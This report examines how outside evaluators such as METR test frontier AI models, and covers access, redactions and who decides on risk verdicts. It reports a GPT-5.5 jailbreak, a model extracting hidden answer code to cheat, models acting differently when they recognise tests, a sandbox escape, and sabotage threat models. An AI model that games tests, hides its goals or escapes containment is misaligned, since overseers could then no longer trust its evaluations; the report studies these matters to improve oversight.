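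Developers may also choose the requests that red-teamers use. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that the safeguards were meant to block. The institute's experts designed the attack. They found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that got harmful answers across those requests, and used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that applied it over long sessions. This was strong evidence of a weakness, because one successful attack shows that safeguards can fail. If the attack had failed, the result would have covered only the kinds of request that OpenAI had thought to include.

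A brief can also leave outsiders some room for their own ideas. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI chose the question and invited biology specialists to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model. The specialists then scored how much the model had helped, and OpenAI collected their answers through surveys.

| Decision | Outsiders' own methods (GPT-5) | Method review (gpt-oss) | Red team (GPT-5.5 cyber safeguards) |
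|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Evaluators | OpenAI, with reviewers' advice | OpenAI |
| Methods | Evaluators | OpenAI, with reviewers' advice | AI Security Institute |
| Access | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Design power overall | Delegated, except for access | Kept | Shared |

### METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI gave METR fairly generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model, in June 2026. According to METR (2026), it could test the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also sent a guide to setting up Codex as a harness, along with its updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR did not report how many days it had for testing.

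Even so, METR could not get a reliable measurement. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
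| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR had chosen the tasks and the marking rule, but it did not consider any of these figures robust. Its conclusion that the model would not enable fully automated AI research therefore depended on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

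METR also judged that Sol did not reach "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds for AI self-improvement. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI makes the stronger claim that the model does not reach even "High", the lower threshold. METR's conclusion is compatible with that claim but does not confirm it.

Anthropic gave METR access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before releasing the model in September 2026. METR (2026) wanted to know whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during Opus 5.5's development, and whether the new model would do so now. It used five tasks, including a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR called the evaluation preliminary, and did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies or assess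 the model's alignment.

In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion about automated research. This may well be true, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's summary could mistake METR's preliminary evaluation for a check on the company's threshold.

Ten days leave little time to write and debug new tasks. METR also had ten days with Mythos 5.1, this time with visible reasoning. METR (2026) based its assessment primarily on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and used its own tests mainly as a supplement. For Mythos 5.2, released later in the autumn, METR (2026) again combined its own testing with information from Anthropic. It referred readers to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*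 (2026) for a broader picture, since it had seen far more internal material for that report.

Evaluators given more time with a model may still lack tasks hard enough to find its limits. In June 2026, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for that, and METR (2026) concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to find the limit by testing alone. The freedom to design tests helps evaluators less when models improve faster than evaluators can write hard tasks. Restricted access did not cause this shortage, but developers could help by giving evaluators earlier notice and more time.

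### How much access is enough?

Nine days apart in May 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research published different answers to the question of who designs the tests. OpenAI's playbook focuses on how evaluators set up tests and report results. OpenAI wants them to state which claim a test supports, which harness and budget they used, and how they checked for problems such as refusals and reward hacking. It also shares advice on eliciting its models' abilities and asks evaluators to run at least one baseline through Codex, which it calls a "common floor".

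This advice should prevent some underestimates, since OpenAI probably knows better than anyone how to get good work out of its own models. Evaluators are free to add stronger methods. OpenAI promises access to reasoning traces "where they are needed" to assess problems such as deception, but it and the evaluators may disagree about when that is. The playbook also doesn't cover how outsiders should test for misalignment, and Apollo's case for deeper access is strongest for those tests.

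*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and the research group AVERI, argues that models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them. A model that behaves well only during tests will pass a black-box evaluation however carefully an outsider designs it. Apollo and OpenAI investigated the effect of this recognition by editing the reasoning of o3. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only read the reasoning could not have run this experiment.

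Evaluators may not be able to tell from a model's reasoning whether it suspects it is being tested. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview, an earlier model, mentioned the possibility of a test in 0.8% of cases, but its internal activations showed signs of unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5%.

Apollo wants evaluators to have, at minimum, the model's raw reasoning and activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. It also proposes that outside testers get access equivalent to what the developer's own staff used, unless the developer can show that outside testers don't need it.

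Apollo has an interest in this argument, because deeper access would help its own work. It also overstates the evidence when it says that evaluators must assume test awareness materially affects every black-box result. In its evaluation of GPT-5.5, Apollo told the model that high scores might lead to restrictions on its release or the removal of some of its abilities. The model showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of samples but still answered almost every question correctly, so awareness does not always lead to worse performance. But the model might have answered honestly *because* it recognised the test, and its answers alone cannot rule that out.

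The parity proposal is persuasive even if test awareness matters less than Apollo fears. Anthropic suppressed internal signals of test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. It therefore has reason to think that tests by outsiders who cannot do the same give too favourable a picture. Apollo wants European guidelines to treat this deeper access as "state of the art", whereas Charnock and colleagues had matched that standard only to AL2 four months earlier.

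After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because such visible cheating suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. But METR was concerned that if future models misbehave less, it might not be able to tell whether they have improved or have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that traditional pre-release testing could not settle this, which would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

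### Why developers limit access

Developers have real security reasons for withholding some access. An evaluator who can see token probabilities may work out a model's size and architecture, which competitors would like to know. Someone who studies a developer's safety filters may learn how to get past them, and a helpful-only model could assist with a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry technical knowledge between them. Deeper access also takes the developer's staff time, and longer tests can delay a release.

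Attackers also target evaluators. They stole one of METR's access keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, according to METR's *Updates*. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a key to an unreleased helpful-only model would have been far more valuable. The model being tested can also be a security risk. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but it would still be risky for an evaluator with poor containment to test a more dangerous model.

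Developers can reduce many of these risks without denying access altogether. They can keep the weights on their own servers and let evaluators run deeper analyses through a controlled interface. They can issue temporary accounts, log what evaluators do, and provide secure rooms for reading sensitive documents. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already use several of these measures. Some technical solutions need more work. In early 2026, secure enclaves, which let people run an analysis without seeing the private data behind it, still required all parties to be online at the same time.

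OpenAI and Anthropic have allowed outsiders to test internal systems more closely. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring and securing its AI agents. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with help from a researcher at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, which an evaluator limited to prompting a model would have had little chance of finding.

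## Who holds the evidence

Evaluators with enough access to find weaknesses in a company's monitoring also see a great deal that the company would rather not publish. There are three bodies of evidence about a model: what the developer records, what it shows an evaluator, and what the public may read. A developer can show an evaluator more without letting the public read more. Between August 2025 and November 2026, METR gained far deeper access to developers' internal evidence, but Anthropic kept METR's most thorough report from including most of the evidence METR found most useful.

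### Records, access and publication

The developer's records limit the other two layers, because evaluators cannot examine what the developer did not record. For instance, OpenAI earlier focused on monitoring its riskiest internal work, which probably left outsiders less to examine from the rest.

Evaluators' access to evidence varies a lot. One evaluator may read only the developer's finished report, while another interviews staff and analyses internal data. Even within an evaluator's own organisation, few people see this material. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions make it safer for developers to share information, but they make it harder for METR's other staff to check their colleagues' interpretation of it.

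Contracts largely determine what reaches the public. A *redaction right* lets a developer remove non-public information from an evaluator's report, and a veto lets it stop publication. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants some control because some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions with whatever evidence they can share. The public has to rely on the evaluator's judgement for the rest.

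### The assurance checklist

An evaluator with a few weeks cannot search a company's records for everything that might undermine its conclusions. METR partly addresses this with an assurance checklist, which lists the assumptions its conclusions depend on. The developer confirms or corrects these assumptions in writing.

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk. It based this conclusion partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, and published a summary of those answers. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before it was published.

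A checklist makes it harder for a developer to stay silent about a known problem, because the developer would have to give a false answer in writing. It also prompts staff to look for problems they might not have thought to mention. But it offers little protection against honest mistakes, since METR may see only the answer and not the records behind it.

### The pilot sabotage review

METR saw much more two months later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full report and the version it planned to publish. It also shared a draft critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used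 to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.

Anthropic completed an assurance checklist too, and METR followed up by asking about:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
- a "deceptive AI persona" that appeared in early versions of the model, and what Anthropic did about it
- how Anthropic had calculated the growth in effective compute between models (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods)
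- how far training might have made the model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour
- whether any employee had blown the whistle on the risk report or the work behind it

Anthropic answered some of METR's questions in writing and others in calls. METR published the checklist of questions but could not publish the answers.

The exchange did improve the public document. An earlier version of METR's review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. METR agreed that the risk was very low.

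Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had weighed its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small, and Anthropic had marked each one. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and how its internal research was going. METR judged the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's to be reasonable.

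Only one group of redactions affected METR's assessment of the report's claims. These redactions covered how much more effective compute Anthropic had used to train Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this evidence, and Anthropic added a note that it had shared an estimate with METR. Readers still did not get the figure, but they learned that an outside organisation had considered it.

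METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have been robust against a developer that tried to game the review. Anthropic chose many of the documents and supplied all the answers, so the review was better suited to finding flaws in an argument made in good faith than to detecting deliberate deception.

### Omissions and vetoes

Readers can see where a marked redaction has removed something, but they may have no way to notice an unmarked omission. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research relied substantially on internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used its models. It summarised the results without publishing the underlying evidence. METR noted in its review that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, and that METR had not considered whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

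Summaries can also leave out important uncertainty. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. The public sentence matched the central estimate but sounded much more certain. METR could notice the difference because it had seen the private version, as its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains. The review also questions whether Anthropic had already crossed a warning threshold.

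METR now opens its reports with a statement about redactions. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which it examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. METR can make such a statement only if its contracts allow it.

By November 2026, METR was working under rules it had set out the month before in a post on its approach. Developers still have a right to redact information, but METR may disclose whether they have used it and whether any finding depends significantly on what they removed.

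Some of METR's work that autumn had different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic redact any part of the review or veto it entirely. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. The review was relatively lightweight and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

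The public got a complete review under a veto, but a heavily redacted one two weeks later under better terms, probably because METR's team for the second report had seen far more that a competitor would want. Evaluators will probably face more redactions as they get deeper access, so the amount of missing text is not a good measure of a company's honesty.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The heavily redacted report was METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR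 used mostly to analyse data.

According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic showed METR measurements from the main stages of training, figures on how it divided its computing power, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It also shared its analyses of how much AI speeds up its work and its forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented.

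On 15 October, two months into METR's stay, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools. The assessment ended two weeks after the announcement, so METR may have had narrower access for much of it. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR never had unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

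METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had achieved between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly that score had risen before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny reported these estimates:

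| Basis of the estimate | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

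METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. According to Lorica, it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the findings may not apply to messier work.

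Some of the published evidence was new and valuable. Mowshowitz observed that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Scores for internal models made that argument much harder to defend. They also helped raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times in an earlier Anthropic system card to about 1.9.

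### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

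METR used its disclosure rights fully. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and wrote that its descriptions covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot see how METR reached its published conclusion that none of them was likely to stop further acceleration.

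Anthropic does not seem to have used its redaction right to protect its reputation. METR published the finding that AI development at the company had roughly doubled in speed, along with its criticism of the August report, and a company trying to hide bad news would have redacted those first.

It is harder to know what the redacted evidence adds. METR's overall estimate is close to the one from Anthropic's index, which readers can examine. The redacted evidence may have strongly confirmed that estimate, or some of it may have supported a higher estimate and some a lower one. Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that the redacted evidence made a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it.

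### Grading the investigation

When readers cannot see the evidence, they can still ask how thorough the investigation was. In January 2026 Miles Brundage of AVERI and colleagues proposed a scale for this in *Frontier AI Auditing*. It has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- AAL-1 is an audit of a particular system within a limited time and with limited access, much like the better outside evaluations that developers already arrange.
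- AAL-2 and AAL-3 call for progressively deeper access and rely less on the company's own word.
- AAL-4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. It is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty.

The pilot sabotage review fits best near AAL-1, because METR relied on documents and answers from Anthropic and did not expect its methods to withstand deliberate gaming. The 2026 assessment went much deeper and probably belongs somewhat higher, but it was still far from AAL-4 because METR left after eleven weeks and never had unrestricted access. Both placements are approximate, because the scale is for audits of a developer's safety and security claims, and in 2026 METR was mainly investigating how fast research was moving.

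A higher-level audit would give the auditor better grounds for confidence, but it would not necessarily let anyone else read the evidence. Redactions could even become a bigger problem, because an auditor at AAL-4 would see more secrets than METR did.

### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR safety report. He gave the company until 4 December to supply it or justify each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

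Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote on its behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave this as a general reason and did not address each redaction. The company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White also conceded the main drawback of withholding the evidence: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

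Byrne replied the same day in a second letter under the same heading, narrowing his request to a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne (2026) recognised the case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of the public report, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

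Anthropic's stated reason is much weaker against this second request. Rivals would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless somebody leaked it, and Anthropic had already trusted METR's staff with the same material. The company might reasonably worry that a parliamentary committee lacks METR's technical expertise or security procedures. In that case, Anthropic could let the committee's advisers read the report at Anthropic's offices, or let the AI Security Institute, with which it already works, read it on the committee's behalf.

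Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but supported a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Unlike a request, which leaves the decision with Anthropic, an enforceable subpoena would take away part of the company's power over the evidence.

### Can standards rest on evidence that few people have seen?

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argued against this kind of secrecy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), six weeks before the redacted report came out. Cotra wrote that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' safety claims was premature because the science of losing control of AI is too young and the claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. For example, companies report alignment scores, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models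 to do well on those tests.

Cotra thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level will probably require shared technical standards that apply to the whole industry. Experts cannot agree on such standards until they know what the risks are, what each company does about them and how well it works. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, and expects three benefits:

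1. Developers could learn from one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it. Social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share such details privately.
2. Scientists outside the companies could help to write the standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from fast progress, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed.
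3. Other experts could judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can more easily get away with hiring a friendly or incompetent one.

The first benefit is very close to what Anthropic fears. Rivals may become safer if they learn how Anthropic monitors its models, but learning how it divides its computing power or which training methods are working may mainly help them make faster progress. Because METR was studying the pace of research, much of its best evidence was probably the kind that would speed rivals up. Anthropic's case for secrecy is therefore stronger here than it would be for a report about monitoring.

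Anthropic can also defend these redactions on safety grounds. It has called for slower development across the industry, and publishing information that speeds up its rivals would work against that. But it also has a commercial reason to keep the same information secret, and outsiders who cannot see the redacted passages cannot tell which reason decided a particular case.

Cotra's third benefit is harder for Anthropic to answer. If the hidden evidence clearly supported one conclusion, readers would only need to trust METR to report it honestly. Because much of it was ambiguous, they also need to trust METR's scientific judgement, which they cannot test without the evidence. In METR's favour, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so its researchers were probably not just reading their own expectations into unclear data.

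Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact intellectual property and that they have limited time to prepare material for publication. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She still believed that the report gave careful readers enough information to interpret its findings about as well as she could. The November assessment does not give its readers enough information to do that.

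Anthropic's own policy proposals make the missing evidence more important. In the letter to Parliament, White mentioned that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Lawmakers would need an agreed way to measure that speed before they could limit it. METR has made the most detailed outside attempt so far to measure it at a frontier developer, but lawmakers don't have access to METR's best evidence.

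Regulators could inspect such evidence privately, but the scientists advising them would need to see enough of it to argue about the method. Anthropic could help by publishing rounded or relative figures, or by releasing some of the material once it is too old to help competitors much. White described the current redactions as a trade-off that the company continues to assess, but gave no date for publishing more of the evidence.

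## Who scores the results

People who have read the same evidence can still disagree about whether a risk is low. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the company's own leaders decide. In 2026 METR got Anthropic to correct parts of its reasoning and publicly criticised other parts, but it had no power to overrule Anthropic's verdicts.

### From a score to a verdict

Interpreting a score requires a threshold. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons probably related to automated research.

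Anthropic defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. In its example, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so the developer would need to achieve roughly that in one year. Doubling each researcher's productivity might not be enough, because someone who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run.

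This pass mark includes a number but still requires much judgement. The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Somebody has to choose the generations and decide when AI's help became significant. It must also be "plausible" that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed in autumn 2026 about how much of their speed-up came from AI, according to Brinsa.

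Whoever decides whether a model passes also has to weigh conflicting evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's models were improving at only about twice the old rate. Someone who gave the polls more weight might have concluded that the models were improving faster than that.

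The company then sets out its argument in writing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security findings, puts the report's length at 186 pages. Anthropic also had Claude, its own AI model, review its misalignment assessment, and included that review in the report. Mowshowitz complained that the company conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. A long argument gives readers more to examine, but the company still decides how much a conceded weakness matters.

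### Who accepts the argument

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, decide whether the argument is adequate. As GovAI explains, version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy also requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the risk a model adds when other developers already have similar models.

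Amodei and McCandlish are two of Anthropic's seven co-founders. The company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its paperwork for selling shares to the public, describes a structure in which the co-founders will jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. The Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the directors, but it does not normally score the risks itself.

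At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the model's capabilities. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the group can determine whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more research. OpenAI's leadership then decides whether to release the model and accept any remaining risk, and the board can reverse that decision.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives three examples of internal bodies that might approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It does not specify which of them decides a given case. Google has since revised the framework.

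Anthropic writes in its own policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and "determine which such arguments are adequate". It acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Until such a body exists, each company decides whether to accept its own arguments.

### When a model passes every test

Low scores are fairly easy to interpret if the testers made a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities. A model that fails simple research tasks cannot replace a research team. If the model passes every task, testers call the test saturated, because they learn only that the model's limit lies somewhere beyond it.

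The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer. A success or failure on one of these five can noticeably change the estimate for a strong model, so METR stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours.

By the time of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, its models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a staff survey to judge whether they could automate research. In August it again rated the risk from automated research as "low". The blog post on the report's security findings said Anthropic was noticeably less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests were saturated.

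Qualitative thresholds leave even more room for judgement. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model can substitute for one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only a few hundred. Evaluators have to infer this from safer proxy tasks, and experts may disagree about how much can be inferred from them.

Developers retain discretion even when a rule includes a number, as xAI's disputed limit on lying showed. Anthropic also updated its threshold for automated AI research between the February and August reports. A revision may make a vague threshold easier to apply, but it prevents readers from directly comparing the two reports' verdicts.

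### Agreement on sabotage

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict when it reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Both judged that the risk of the model's misaligned actions substantially enabling a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic considered eight ways in which this could happen, such as the model planting flaws in code to help a future misaligned model, or poisoning that model's training data. It supported its verdict with four general claims, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rated separately:

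| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
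| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harmful actions very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Significant issues | Agree |

METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals. If it could, Anthropic's failure to find dangerous ones would be much less reassuring. METR thought the model might recognise the artificial scenarios Anthropic used, and pointed to minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Anthropic had never said what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals, so METR could question Anthropic's interpretation but could not show that the model had failed.

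METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The main evidence was a small staff survey, and METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities.

METR's work affected the text of the sabotage report. METR reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public report to be revised along the lines of the later one (METR, 2026). Anthropic also answered some criticisms privately. For example, METR wanted to know more about whether the model's training tasks rewarded power-seeking. Anthropic shared more results and disclosed that its automated scan had failed on 4% of the training environments. After learning that staff had done a basic check of those environments, METR reduced this criticism from significant to minor.

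In another private answer, Anthropic told METR that its own experiments on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, had problems. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained mistakes.

METR could get answers and corrections by reviewing the report, but it could not supply the missing tests that way. It also acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is useful, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

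### Sixteen employees and a survey

METR's second review of Anthropic's claims about Opus 4.6 was much more critical. In its February risk report, Anthropic judged that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or any of Anthropic's weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that the report did not adequately support that judgment.

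Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the model's software tools. They thought it could not, so Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to fully automating AI research. It used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, and concluded that the risk in those fields was low too.

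METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises almost every part of the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees could have thought there was a 40% chance and the survey would still have recorded unanimous doubt. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.
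- Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant, but did not do the same for the employees whose answers implied less risk. It reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.
- Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question.
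- The survey opened by telling staff that it was a main input on "ruling out or in" the next safety level for AI research. A label above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing might have encouraged lower answers.
- People are often poor judges of how much AI affects their work. METR had seen this in its own 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had actually slowed them down.

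Selective follow-up can bias a survey even if nobody pressures the respondents. Some employees may have given answers that were too low because they misunderstood the question, and Anthropic would not have found those mistakes. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, but it received only summaries of the conversations.

METR also disputed the reasoning that followed from the survey. METR argued that if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction, progress could speed up enormously without full automation. A model that cannot replace every researcher could therefore still create the danger Anthropic was worried about. METR thought AI research was probably a good early proxy for other fields, but it wanted Anthropic to argue the point.

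METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated an important scientific field during months of public use. As with the sabotage report, some of this evidence became available only after release. Public use cannot provide such reassurance about "Model 2", an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, because Anthropic did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

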